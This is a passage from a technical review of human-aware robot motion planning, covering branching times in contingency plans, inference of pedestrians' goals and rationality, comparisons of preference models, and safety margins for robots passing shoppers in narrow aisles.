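The guess left time for three or four observations. To get from even odds to 90% confidence in four observations, each would have to favour the true hypothesis by a factor of at least 1.7. The car often had to pick a continuation before it could identify the right hypothesis, and by then there might be no path that was safe under both.

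When the car used the worst-case time, its average clearance was nearly the same whatever it believed at the start. Starting from an even belief, it also finished about 3.5 metres closer to its goal than the car that guarded against every preference throughout. A wrong starting belief reduced its progress rather than its safety, which a designer would prefer.

Individual runs varied widely around these averages, though. From an even belief, the closest distance had a mean of 0.55 metres and a standard deviation of 0.77, so the figures don't rule out contact in some runs. The planner penalised collisions heavily but didn't forbid them. Bajcsy and colleagues also say that they included the 0.33-second guess to show how an uninformed branching time can fail. The comparison is good evidence that branching much too early is dangerous, but it provides little evidence about a short branching time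 that has been carefully tuned.

### What the robot believes at the start

The starting belief matters just as much when the robot learns reward weights. In the bookstore study, the robot kept a single estimate of w, the weight a person puts on staying away from obstacles, and adjusted it after each observation:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α ∇[ Q(x_H, u_H; θ̂) − average of Q over the predicted actions ]

The gradient is with respect to θ̂, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The weight w goes up if the person keeps farther from the shelves than the robot predicted, and down if she heads more directly for her goal.

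Bajcsy and colleagues asked which values of w the robot's estimate could reach from each starting value, and how soon. A robot that started at w = 0.9, expecting someone who mainly avoids obstacles, needed about 4.7 seconds to learn that the person mainly wanted to reach her goal (w = 0.1). One that started at w = 0.25 could reach any other value in under 2.2 seconds. The first robot took longer because shelves blocked the person's direct path, and her detour around them looked like a wish to avoid obstacles.

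These are the earliest times by which some sequence of observations could bring the estimate to the right value, but the person in the shop may not produce that sequence. A designer can use the 4.7 seconds to reject a starting estimate, since a robot that has to be right within three seconds can't start from an estimate that takes at least 4.7 seconds to correct. Knowing that the estimate could be right after 2.2 seconds isn't enough to justify dropping the cautious assumption then. That would require the worst-case time, which Bajcsy and colleagues computed for the intersection but not for these weights.

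The result also covers only one starting position in one bookstore. Although 0.25 was a good estimate to learn from, it may not be safe to act on while the robot is still learning. A robot that expects shoppers to cut close to the shelves may leave too little room for one who walks down the middle.

A robot that tracks its confidence through β has a similar problem, because it has to learn that its model is wrong. Bajcsy and colleagues computed the shortest time in which a robot could become 90% sure that β = 0 instead of 1, for eight starting beliefs and 121 starting positions. The more the robot trusted its model at the start, the longer this took. (It also varied with where in the bookstore the person stood.)

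The seven headings used earlier to illustrate β give a feel for the size of the effect. A step at 45° from the expected line is about six times as likely at β = 0 as at β = 1. With an observation every 0.45 seconds, as in the bookstore, and a step at 45° every time, the detection times are:

| Starting belief that the model is wrong | Observations needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.9 s |
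| 10% | 3 | 1.4 s |
| 1% | 4 | 1.8 s |
| 0.1% | 6 | 2.7 s |

Smaller departures take longer to detect, and some at first make the robot more confident in its model. A shopper who begins to drift towards an unlisted goal at 15° has this effect, because a step at that angle is slightly more likely at β = 1 than at β = 0. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot has to replan faster than the best-case time, or it can't react in time to behaviour outside its model.

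A robot can also shorten the wait by making people's responses more informative. In the table for two hypotheses, raising r from 1.1 to 1.5 cuts the wait from 24 observations to 6. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a planner that searches a tree of alternating robot and human moves for robot moves that advance the task and also make the person's later moves more revealing. The robot carries out the first of these moves, and the planner searches again. However, the planner predicts the person's replies using the goal it currently rates most likely. If that goal is wrong, the chosen move may be less revealing than predicted.

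### Replanning with a limit on risk

*RACP* raises two objections to worst-case branching times. First, they assume the worst behaviour from other drivers, so they give the latest moment at which the robot could become certain, and it usually becomes certain sooner. Second, calculating them requires a grid over the state space, which makes the method hard to use with several people. At the intersection, the other car's position and heading plus the robot's belief make four coordinates. A second driver would bring the total to eight, which is too many for a grid in practice.

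The alternative in *RACP* is to branch at a fixed time, update the belief after every observation and replan at every step. The planner rejects any plan that carries too much risk. For each other vehicle and each step k of the plan,

risk = γᵏ × (probability of collision) × (severity)

and the largest value along the plan must stay below 5%. Severity grows with the speed at which the two vehicles would meet. The factor γ is at most 1 and lets distant dangers count for less. Up to the branching time, the plan has to meet the limit for every intention of the other drivers, and afterwards each continuation has to meet it for its own. Because the formula includes severity and γ, a limit of 5% isn't the same as a 5% chance of collision.

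Simulations of a T-junction with two other cars used 5-second plans and varied the branching time from 0.2 seconds to the full 5, with 100 runs for each value. The highest risk rose as the branching time got shorter. At 2.0 seconds or less, the car sometimes found no plan within the risk limit and had to take the least risky one available. At 2.4 seconds, it stayed within the limit.

The next table compares this fixed time with three ways of updating the branching time at every step, including a hindsight oracle like the one in Peters and colleagues' tests.

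| Branching time | Average progress | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 91.7 m | 4.64% |
| Fixed at 2.4 s | 91.3 m | 4.61% |
| Entropy formula of Peters and colleagues | 89.9 m | 4.26% |
| Until the possible futures diverge by a set distance | 88.8 m | 4.18% |

Knowing the true time would have gained the car less than half a metre. A planner that looked for a single path safe against every intention averaged 83.2 metres, so most of the benefit came from branching at a roughly suitable time.

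Constant replanning helps explain why the exact branching time mattered so little. The car carries out only the first step of each plan, then makes a new one that guards against every likely intention for the next 2.4 seconds, so the branching time keeps moving later while the car is uncertain. In one run, the car became highly certain about both drivers only at the 76th time step. Even if each step lasted only a tenth of a second, that would be 7.6 seconds, about three times the branching time. The car didn't need to be certain after 2.4 seconds, as long as it could still find an acceptable plan each time it replanned.

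Nothing guarantees that the car will know the person's preference by the branching time. *RACP* acknowledges that if this time is too short, the car can end up in a state from which it can't recover. A time that worked and one that broke the risk limit differed by only 0.4 seconds, and the tests supporting 2.4 seconds used the same kinds of scenario as the main results. Another junction, or a shop aisle, would need its own value. *RACP* leaves the question of how to derive that value from the car's ability to brake and steer to future work. The tests also left out the worst-case time-to-learn, so they don't show how much progress the car would have lost by using it.

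Other researchers make the branching time part of the plan. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes a method that optimises it together with the path. According to the review, searching over branching times can be too slow for dense traffic, and such methods rely heavily on accurate uncertainty estimates from the predictor. In Lechardoy and colleagues' planner, the branching time for the second person depends on what is assumed about the first. If the first has gone left, for example, the planner recalculates the belief for that case and uses it to estimate how long the uncertainty about the second will last. This avoids the grid, but the entropy formula still makes the estimate optimistic.

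### When the person changes her mind

Both the worst-case calculation and the table of observations assume that the person has one goal throughout. Lu and colleagues give the example of a grocery shopper whose goals are the items on the shelves, and who has a new goal each time she picks one up. They also mention a person who suddenly stops to check her phone.

A robot that uses plain Bayesian updating is slow to detect a new goal, just as it is slow to detect a change in β, and the delay grows with the time the person has spent pursuing the old goal. Suppose the robot has watched a shopper walk towards the milk for 5 seconds, at ten observations a second. Each observation multiplies the odds that she wants milk rather than cereal by 1.5. She then turns towards the cereal, and each new observation shifts the odds towards cereal by the same factor. The robot needs 50 observations to get back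 to even odds and another 6 to become 90% confident that she wants cereal, which takes 5.6 seconds.

A hidden Markov model deals with this by allowing the unseen goal to change between observations. If h is the probability of a change and there are two goals, the robot first adjusts its belief in each,

b⁻(θ) = (1 − h) b(θ) + h [1 − b(θ)]

and then applies Bayes' rule to b⁻. Fisac and colleagues' mixing rule for β works in the same way. With h = 0.01, which means a change every 10 seconds on average, the robot's belief in the cereal never falls below about 2% while she walks towards the milk. After she turns, it needs 14 observations to reach 90%, or 1.4 seconds instead of 5.6.

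As with β, the robot then never becomes completely sure, and the limit on its confidence can be low. If each observation favours the truth by a factor of only 1.1 and she changes goals every 5 seconds on average, the robot's confidence in her true goal never rises above about 84%. A robot that requires 90% would have to keep the cautious assumption for the whole encounter. How long the assumption must last therefore depends on both how quickly the robot learns and how often people change their minds.

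Lu and colleagues describe a person's goal and β as a hidden Markov model for this reason, but their published update is Bayes' rule without a term for switching. Their forecast also uses the robot's current belief for every future step. The robot can recompute the forecast 125 times a second and still rely on an old goal, because recomputing it more often doesn't provide more evidence about what the person wants.

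Even if a robot's belief about a person's goal is correct now, it becomes less reliable the further ahead the robot plans. If a shopper changes goals every 10 seconds on average, at random moments, the chance that she still has her present goal falls to 95% after half a second. If she changes once a minute on average, the chance takes about 3 seconds to fall that far. A contingency plan that commits to one continuation for several seconds therefore relies on her keeping the same goal, unless the robot can still abandon that continuation safely.

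Hu and colleagues warn that treating the robot's current belief as fixed can make the robot too cautious and, in extreme cases, lead to catastrophic failures. In their example, a robot believes that a driver intends to stay in her lane and then plans as if she always will. Their belief-space policy avoids this by planning for the possibility that hypotheses it has set aside will become plausible again.

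Some evidence for this comes from their vehicle and pedestrian crossing with 18 coordinates. They compared the belief-space policy with a planner that also dropped unlikely hypotheses but didn't plan for their return. Against an ordinary noisy walker, the comparison planner failed in 6% of 1,000 trials, and the belief-space policy in 0.5%. Against an adversary that stayed inside the inferred bound, the rates were 31.2% and 5.7%. The results show the value of preparing for the robot's belief to change, but each trial had one hidden type and one hidden goal, so the trials didn't test a person whose goal changes.

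A robot can also re-check a narrowed assumption while using it. Hu's certified filter checks only the starting state against the trusted inference region, and the result covers the next ten seconds. For longer encounters, Hu suggests repeating the test along the way, so that the robot can keep relying on the narrowed assumption only if it passes again.

The tests can't catch every change, since the inference had still gone wrong in almost all the failures that remained in the trusted region. The certificate also allows a failure rate of up to 0.79% in each ten-second period. If the periods were independent, a minute-long encounter could fail up to 4.6% of the time. Hu's proof covers starting states sampled from the region by a fixed procedure. The states a robot reaches after ten seconds near a person may be harder, so repeating the test, though sensible, doesn't by itself extend the certificate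 to a whole minute.

### Measurements that would decide between the methods

No experiment has compared the two main proposals for the first duration with each other. Bajcsy and colleagues compared the worst-case time with a deliberately poor guess, and *RACP* compared a tuned fixed time with an oracle and two estimates. Researchers could test both planners, and one that guards throughout, in the same encounters, with each replanning equally often. If the worst-case planner made almost as much progress as the fixed-time one, designers would have little reason to accept a branching time that comes without a bound. If the worst-case planner hardly ever branched before the encounter ended, the objection in *RACP* would be right for that setting.

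Those encounters would have to include people who change their goals after the robot has branched, because a planner that never rechecks goals can still do well when they stay constant. To show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 1%, researchers would need 299 encounters without a collision. If the claim is about people who change their goals, all 299 encounters would have to include such a change.

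Setting either duration for a shop requires recordings of shoppers near a moving robot. Researchers could use them to measure how strongly each step indicates a shopper's goal and how often she changes it. If shoppers keep a goal for 30 seconds and reveal it within one second, a robot can safely gain a lot by narrowing the set of goals it guards against. If they take three seconds to reveal a goal and change it every five, the robot would have to guard against the other goals almost all the time.

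## How preference models are set and compared

A robot uses its preference model to judge how strongly each of a shopper's steps favours one hypothesis over another, so a poor model makes both its forecast and its waiting time wrong. A designer chooses much of the model before the robot meets anyone. The table lists five of these choices, each with a poor setting that could cause trouble in an aisle 2 metres wide.

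| Choice | Poor setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The reward covers distance to the goal and to obstacles, but not reading labels | The robot passes between her and the shelf just as she steps closer to read |
| Hypotheses | The list has only people who walk 0.3 m from the left shelf and people who walk 0.3 m from the right | She walks down the middle, and the robot heads for a gap that isn't there |
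| Prior | The robot starts out 95% sure that people will ignore it | It stops for shoppers who would have made room |
| Rationality coefficient β | β is far too low | The robot can't rule out any step she might take, so it waits for the aisle to empty |
| Probability threshold | The robot ignores anything less likely than 5%, but 4% of shoppers turn back | It follows too closely behind a shopper who turns around |

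A designer can't make all of these choices separately. If every reward weight doubles and β halves, βQ and every prediction stay the same, so no amount of data can determine both β and the scale of the weights. In the bookstore model, the two weights add up to one, which avoids this problem. β also depends on the units of measurement. If a designer takes β = 10 from a model that measures distance in metres and uses it in software that measures in centimetres, the predictions are those the original model would give with β = 1,000.

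### What the models predict

Suppose a shopper is walking straight at a display. One route goes around it to the left and three similar routes go around it to the right, all equally good. The noisily rational model gives the left route a 25% probability because it is one of four options. A model that corrects for similarity gives it about 50%. If a queue sometimes blocks the left side, a risk-aware model may predict that she avoids that side even when it is faster on average. A constant-velocity model predicts that she walks into the display, and a neural network predicts whatever people did in similar-looking recordings.

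The evidence for the risk-aware model comes from Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2021), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. They asked people which of two towers of cups they would build together with a robot arm. The stable tower earned 20 points. The unstable tower earned 105 if it stood but collapsed four times out of five, averaging 21. The noisily rational model predicts an even split at β = 0 and a majority for the unstable tower at any higher β. In the online study, 84% chose the stable tower, which no value of β can explain.

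Their alternative is cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. It transforms rewards and probabilities before they enter the exponential:

v(R) = R^a for gains, and −λ(−R)^c for losses

w(p) = p^k / [ p^k + (1−p)^k ]^(1/k)

If a is below 1, each extra point counts for less than the one before. A λ above 1 makes losses count for more than gains, and a k below 1 makes small probabilities look larger than they are. With a = 0.5 and undistorted probabilities, the stable tower is worth √20 = 4.47 and the unstable one 0.2 × √105 = 2.05. With β = 0.7, the model predicts almost exactly the split that Kwon and colleagues observed.

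Ten people also built towers with a real arm. When the arm used the noisily rational model, it often reached for a cup that the person wanted. With the risk-aware model, the person and the arm finished sooner, and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

The risk-aware model's advantage depends on the situation. In another study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light, where they could stop and pay a late fee or go on and risk a $500 ticket. Most people stopped, whether the light would turn red 95% of the time or only 5%. Both models fitted equally well in the 95% case, where stopping was the better choice, but the risk-aware model fitted much better in the 5% case. When one option was far better than the other, however, people chose it in 93% of trials. In the driving and online tower studies, Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had fitted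 them to, which favours the risk-aware model because it has more parameters. They warn that this model could overfit if the robot has little data.

The similarity correction comes from Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*. They divide the weight of each path ξ by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp( R(ξ) ) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

where s is close to its maximum when two paths have similar features and falls towards zero as they differ. Three near-identical paths then share the weight of one.

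An experiment tested this using drawings of a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants chose the left. Another group saw two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The noisily rational model predicts that the share choosing left drops to 23%, and the corrected model predicts no change. The actual share was 41%, which differs significantly from the noisily rational model's prediction but not from the corrected model's. However, this group had only 37 people, so the true share could plausibly lie between about 25% and 57%. Choosing a line on a screen is also quite different from walking around a display.

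Ziebart and colleagues object that applying the exponential to single actions favours a route that shares its first turn with no other. The behaviour of Bobu and colleagues' participants suggests that favouring such a route may be closer to what people do if the routes that do share a turn are nearly the same.

A constant-velocity model has no preferences at all. It takes a person's last movement and repeats it:

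ŷ(t + k) = y(t) + k [ y(t) − y(t−1) ]

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) calls the constant velocity model simple but effective, and planners still use it. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) applies it to everyone who walks in a straight line. The model predicts destinations poorly. In *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020), its forecasts included the place where the person ended up 39% of the time, compared with 95% for a model built from clusters of recorded paths. That measure favours forecasts with several destinations, though, because adding another can never lower the score.

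### Four ways to keep score

The oldest yardstick for a preference model is the error in its weights. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, compare it with the error in the path that the weights produce. They study a robot that shows its user two paths at a time and learns from her choices what she wants from it. If θ is her true vector of weights and θ̂ the estimate, the two errors are

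weight error = ½ [ 1 − θ·θ̂ / (‖θ‖ ‖θ̂‖) ]

path error = (cost to her of the robot's path) / (cost to her of the best path) − 1

In the earlier example, the robot can take a 6-metre route with 4 seconds close to the shopper or a 9-metre detour. The detour is better if her dislike of closeness, w, is more than 0.75 points a second. If her true w is 0.7, an estimate of 0.8 is nearly right, but it sends the robot on the detour, which gives a path error of about 2%. An estimate of 0.1 has a weight error about 60 times as large, but the robot still takes the best route.

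To test whether path error or weight error better predicts behaviour in new scenes, Wilde and colleagues simulated 40 users and made 200 estimates of each one's weights. They scored every estimate in one driving scene and then in five others, where the second car started from a different state. Path error in the first scene correlated at 0.92 with path error in the new scenes, while weight error correlated at only 0.28. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

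In a third task, the user marked 18 areas of a building as good or bad for robot traffic, and neither error predicted the results for a new start and goal. Each weight applied to one area, so a trip gave no information about the areas it didn't cross. A shop robot that learns which corners the owner wants it to avoid would have the same problem in a new aisle.

Calculating path error requires a person's true weights, which researchers have only for simulated users. For real people, they usually compare the forecast with recorded motion, using either the probability it assigned to what the person did or its average distance from the person's actual path. Both scores count every moment equally. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 99 ordinary steps and 0.001 to a sudden swerve, while another assigns 0.7 and 0.05. The first has the better log-likelihood, −29.0 against −38.3.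 But if the robot ignores motions with a probability below 0.01, only the second model would have kept it out of the way of the swerve.

The remaining way to compare models is to see what happens when a robot plans with them among people who can react to it. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Aslam, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) tested a delivery robot using the same planner with two predictors. One assumed constant velocity, and the other was Social-Implicit, a small neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians. In ten scenes for each predictor, one to three people walked set routes across the robot's path.

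| People | Predictor | Average forecast error | Closest distance | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural network | 0.46 m | 0.50 m | 14.8 s |
| 1 | Constant velocity | 1.66 m | 0.31 m | 18.8 s |
| 2 | Neural network | 0.56 m | 0.30 m | 24.8 s |
| 2 | Constant velocity | 0.75 m | 0.22 m | 19.8 s |
| 3 | Neural network | 0.56 m | 0.26 m | 21.2 s |
| 3 | Constant velocity | 0.94 m | 0.19 m | 18.7 s |

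The network had the smaller error and kept the robot farther from people every time, but the robot took longer when there were two or three people. A designer who cares most about delay would therefore rank the two predictors differently from a designer who cares most about clearance.

Another measure divides the forecast error by the predicted spread. The network did worse than constant velocity on this measure with two people (5.4 against 3.2) and with three (5.6 against 4.4). Its predicted spread was about 85% smaller, which more naturally suggests overconfidence than the broader, more cautious forecasts that Aslam and colleagues infer. The planner also kept a fixed distance from each predicted position whatever the spread, so wider forecasts can't explain the extra clearance. Each result rests on only three or four runs, and constant velocity did worst with a single person, which suggests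 the particular scenes had a large effect.

### When the reward model is wrong

A robot that infers reward weights from behaviour needs a model of how people turn rewards into actions, and that model is always somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much of the error carries over into the weights. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real action probabilities P and the modelled ones P̂:

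KL = Σ_u P(u) ln [ P(u) / P̂(u) ]

It is zero when the two match. If a shopper steps left 60% of the time and the model predicts 53%, it is about 0.01.

Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that, in tasks with continuous actions, a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the robot learns a person's weights accurately. For any recorded data and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation and for every θ, and who would most likely have produced the data, but whose weights the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two allowed weight vectors. The proof changes this person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, not at nearly identical ones. They consider such people unlikely to exist.

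Under an extra condition, the error is bounded:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the typical error in the weights is at most 0.2. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves as θ changes. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, so an action that loses probability as a weight rises can't regain it as the weight rises further.

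This condition can fail in the aisle. A shopper who hardly minds being close to shelves might go left through a narrow gap. One who minds more might go right, where there is more room, and one who minds strongly might go left again to take another aisle. The condition also has to hold in every state. Where the shelves leave her only one possible next step, whatever her preference, the curve is flat, c is zero and the bound is uninformative.

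The experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards. Small errors in the model of their behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. Ten real people played Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The robot had to infer the pad's position from their play. Its estimate steadily improved as Hong and colleagues moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards the way these people played.

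*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming noisy rationality, the standard model, made the inferred rewards much worse when the person was short-sighted. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias was enough, even with the wrong strength. These results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, which allows a large error when the assumed model diverges greatly from the person's behavior, as noisy rationality can from short-sightedness. The bound also covers only the error in the weights, which is a poor guide to what the robot will do, according to Wilde and colleagues' results.

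Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared three approaches by how well a robot car drove with each. One inferred a human driver's reward weights, another trained a neural network to predict his actions, and the third learned what to do by trial and error, without a model of him. In the simulation, trucks blocked the middle and right lanes of a three-lane road ahead of the robot, and the human driver was coming up from behind. The robot did best if it moved into the left lane in front of the driver, who would slow down for it.

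The robot that modeled the driver with a reward merged in front of him from the start. The modeled reward included avoiding collisions, so the robot predicted he would brake. The neural network was first trained on a driver alone on the road and predicted no reaction, so the robot using it waited for him to pass. More data didn't help, even when it came from the robot's own encounters, because a robot that always waits never observes anyone making room. The network caught up only when it was given data from a robot that already drove optimally, and it needed about ten times as much data. Learning by trial and error needed several orders of magnitude more data and still performed worse.

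Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways that broke the reward model's assumptions, such as giving him blind spots or making him plan only one step ahead. The robot with the reward model still did at least as well as the one with the network. With an aggressive driver who wanted to stay in front, it did better because it overestimated how much he would slow down. This error led it to merge, which improved its performance over the whole drive. Because it planned only five steps ahead, it would not have merged with a correct forecast.

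Swamy and colleagues don't treat this as a reason to prefer bad forecasts, since the same error could hurt the robot's performance in a different task. The score was also a reward that combined progress with penalties for collisions, so a bold merge that scores higher isn't necessarily safer.

### Learning how people react

The network's failure on the road raises a problem for safety filters too. A filter keeps the robot at a distance from people, where it can't learn how they respond to it. In *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya and Liu (2022) measured this in simulation by separating intrinsic uncertainty, about how a person moves on her own, from interactive uncertainty, about how she reacts to the robot.

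The simulated person was drawn to her goal and pushed away from the robot, more strongly at close range. The robot updated its model of her at every step and followed one of three strategies. It sought out states where its model was uncertain, avoided them, or ignored the uncertainty and headed for its goal. A safety controller corrected any action that would break the minimum distance if she were anywhere within three standard deviations of the forecast. The table gives the average number of corrections in 100 steps, over ten starting arrangements.

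| What the robot has to learn | Seeks uncertainty | Avoids it | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How she moves on her own | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| How she reacts to the robot | 19.7 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| Both | 13.2 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

When the robot only had to learn how the person moved on her own, neither its strategy nor the safety controller made a difference. When it had to learn her reactions, the robot that sought uncertainty learned the best model, as tested on new encounters. The safety controller made that model worse by keeping the robot at a distance. This effect disappeared when Pandya and Liu made the person react from farther away, because the robot could then observe her reactions without coming too close.

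A robot's forecast error during one encounter can be a poor guide to how well it will forecast in new ones. Of the three robots, the one that avoided uncertainty had the fastest drop in error during the encounter, because it had moved away from the person and no longer affected her. Its forecasts in new encounters were the worst.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, propose a method for learning another agent's reward while interacting with it, when the two have partly conflicting aims. The algorithm repeatedly fits the other agent's reward to what happened and then adjusts the robot's policy, and they prove that it converges. But the robot maximises its own reward with no separate safety constraint, so it would need a safety filter in the early rounds near real people. That filter might again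 limit what the robot learns.

### Whether better prediction makes a robot safer

Better forecasts should make a robot safer. *CoCoNav* (2026) notes that prediction errors matter with any forecaster once a planner uses predicted positions to enforce clearance. Kwon and colleagues' robot arm got in people's way less with the better model, and Aslam and colleagues' robot kept its distance better.

More accurate forecasts do not always lead to better navigation. In the closed-loop tests of *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025), the predictor behind the best navigation didn't consistently have the smallest forecast errors. One version of the planner seemed to make people run away from the robot, which a designer who measured only clearance might count as a success. In the trials of *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), volunteers met a robot head-on. Making the controller respond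 to the projected time to collision improved the safety measures. Adding a forecast brought little further improvement, perhaps because only one person was walking towards the robot.

Better prediction probably helps when it corrects errors that would have made the robot act worse, and prediction error averaged over all moments is a weak measure of that. A direct test would compare collisions across predictors using the same planner and encounters, with the clearance adjusted so that the robot takes equally long to reach its goal with each predictor. Researchers could also degrade one predictor in known steps to see whether collisions rise with its error. Reliably detecting a fall in the collision rate from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 encounters per predictor, compared with the ten that Aslam and colleagues had. For now, running that many encounters requires simulation.

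### Whether low confidence reveals a missing preference

Designers who infer β can answer the worry about missing features by arguing that β will fall if a person cares about something outside the model. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies this idea to a robot arm. People demonstrated motions that reflected a particular concern, which the robot's features did not always include. When someone steered the arm clear of a laptop and the robot had a laptop feature, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β.

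Kwon and colleagues' tower study offers some support for the other half of the argument. Their noisily rational model of the online choices had a log KL divergence of −1.3. A prediction that half the people build each tower would score about −1.4, so the best fit was close to β = 0. A robot observing those choices would rightly have lowered its confidence in the model.

A robot can grow more confident in a model that predicts people's choices wrongly, as it would in Bobu and colleagues' grid. The model's parameter β sets how strongly it expects people to favor paths with higher reward. All the good paths in the grid had the same reward, so the model predicts the same split between left and right at any β, and that split is wrong. Only the bad path through the obstacle could change the robot's estimate of β, and the estimate rises when people avoid that path.

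A preference missing from the model can also produce the same movements as one the model includes. If the floor beside a shelf is wet, a shopper who avoids the water walks just like one who dislikes shelves. The bookstore robot would infer a high w with high confidence and predict that she will also stay in the middle of the next aisle, where the floor is dry.

The robot's confidence in its model, β, may also fall because a shopper is reading her phone. Suppose 5% of shoppers have a preference that the model lacks, and β falls for 90% of them and for 10% of everyone else. Only about a third of the drops would come from shoppers with the missing preference. The cause hardly affects what the robot does if it slows down in either case, but it matters to a designer deciding whether to add a feature to the model.

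To test the argument, researchers could ask some participants to avoid a floor marking that the robot's model doesn't include, give others a distracting task on their phones, and leave the rest alone. In some layouts, the path around the marking should be one that the model already explains. The researchers would measure how often β falls while the robot can still stop, in each group and layout. If β falls as often for the distracted participants as for those avoiding the marking, the robot can use it to decide when to slow down, but the designer can't use it to identify what the model lacks.

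## How margins respond to these assumptions in cluttered spaces

In an open hall, a robot with a poor forecast can make up for it by keeping its distance. Between shelves it has little distance to keep. Suppose the aisle is 3 metres wide and a shopper walks down the middle at 1.2 metres a second. She and the robot each have a radius of 0.3 metres. The robot hugs one shelf, which puts its centre 1.2 metres to the side of hers, and they touch when their centres are 0.6 metres apart. She can therefore drift 0.6 metres sideways before contact is possible. If she never turns more than an angle α from her line, the drift takes at least

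t = (W/2 − 0.9) / (1.2 sin α)

seconds, where W is the width of the aisle in metres. If she may take any heading, her fastest drift is straight sideways, and sin α becomes 1. The robot can certify a pass for the time t, because no movement it has allowed for leads to contact sooner.

| Headings allowed | 2 m aisle | 3 m aisle | 4 m aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Within 45° | 0.1 s | 0.7 s | 1.3 s |
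| Within 30° | 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 1.8 s |
| Within 15° | 0.3 s | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |

If the robot drives at 0.8 metres a second and a pedestrian walks straight on, the two are level for 0.6 seconds. In the 3-metre aisle, a robot that assumes the pedestrian could turn in any direction therefore can't certify the pass as safe, even if it waits until they draw level. A robot that assumes a turn of at most 15° can commit to the pass while the pedestrian is still about 3 metres away.

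Narrowing the headings from "any" to 15° multiplies the certified time by 3.9 at every width. This adds 2.6 seconds in the 4-metre aisle, 1.4 in the 3-metre aisle and only 0.2 in the 2-metre aisle, so a better preference model helps least in the narrowest aisle. Width matters so much because the first 1.8 metres give her no room to drift. Widening the aisle by a third, from 3 metres to 4, therefore lengthens every certified time by 83%.

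Her position and speed matter as much as her preferences. If she walks 30 centimetres closer to the robot's side of the 3-metre aisle, all the certified times halve, just as the time does when the allowed angle grows from 15° to 30°. If she hurries at 1.8 metres a second, they fall by a third. In the earlier seven-heading example, a robot keeps these three angles at β = 2, 1 and 0, so a complete loss of confidence cuts the certified time from 1.9 seconds to 0.7.

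The sideways test is conservative because it ignores where the shopper is along the aisle. Suppose she may turn up to 30° and the robot starts its pass when their centres are 1.5 metres apart lengthwise. If she turns towards it at once and keeps going, they draw level after 1.14 seconds, which is longer than the certified second, so the test rejects the pass. But by the time she has drifted far enough sideways to touch the robot, it has moved partly past her, and their bodies never come closer than 8 centimetres. A full reachable-set calculation would accept this pass. Neither calculation protects against a wrong speed or a shopper pushing a trolley.

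### Why a better forecast may not unfreeze the robot

With more people, the robot may have no route it can certify as safe. If a shopper on an open floor can take any heading, the positions where the robot could touch her two seconds from now fill a disc of radius 3 metres, or 28 square metres. Ten shoppers can rule out up to 280 square metres. A planner that must avoid all of that area stops the robot or sends it on a long detour, although people walk through the same crowd without trouble. This is the freezing robot problem, the subject of *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010), a paper on navigation in dense crowds.

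The obvious remedy is to forecast each person more precisely. Trautman and Krause argue that this isn't enough, and Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the argument in full. A planner usually looks for the robot path ξ with the lowest expected cost, given the paths y₁ to yₙ that n people may take:

J(ξ) = E[ c(ξ, y₁, …, yₙ) ]

The cost c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. If the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, the expectation disappears and J(ξ) equals c(ξ, y₁, …, yₙ). Each extra person raises the cost of some paths and lowers the cost of none. As more people are added, the cost of even the best path keeps rising until no acceptable path is left.

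This can happen when three friends walk abreast in the 3-metre aisle. If their centres are 0.8 metres apart, they leave 0.4 metres on each side and 0.2 metres between them, and the robot needs 0.6 metres. Even with a perfect forecast of their paths, the robot would conclude that it can't get through. But if the friends moved a little closer together, all four would fit side by side with 0.6 metres to spare.

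The "perfect" forecast in this argument is fixed before the robot chooses its path, so it can't include the friends moving aside in response. A forecast of how they would react to each possible robot path would already be a model of cooperation. The argument is therefore against relying on better forecasts of each person separately, and it leaves open how dense a crowd must be before such forecasts fail. Trautman accepts that more precise individual forecasts help in sparser crowds.

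### Counting on people to make room

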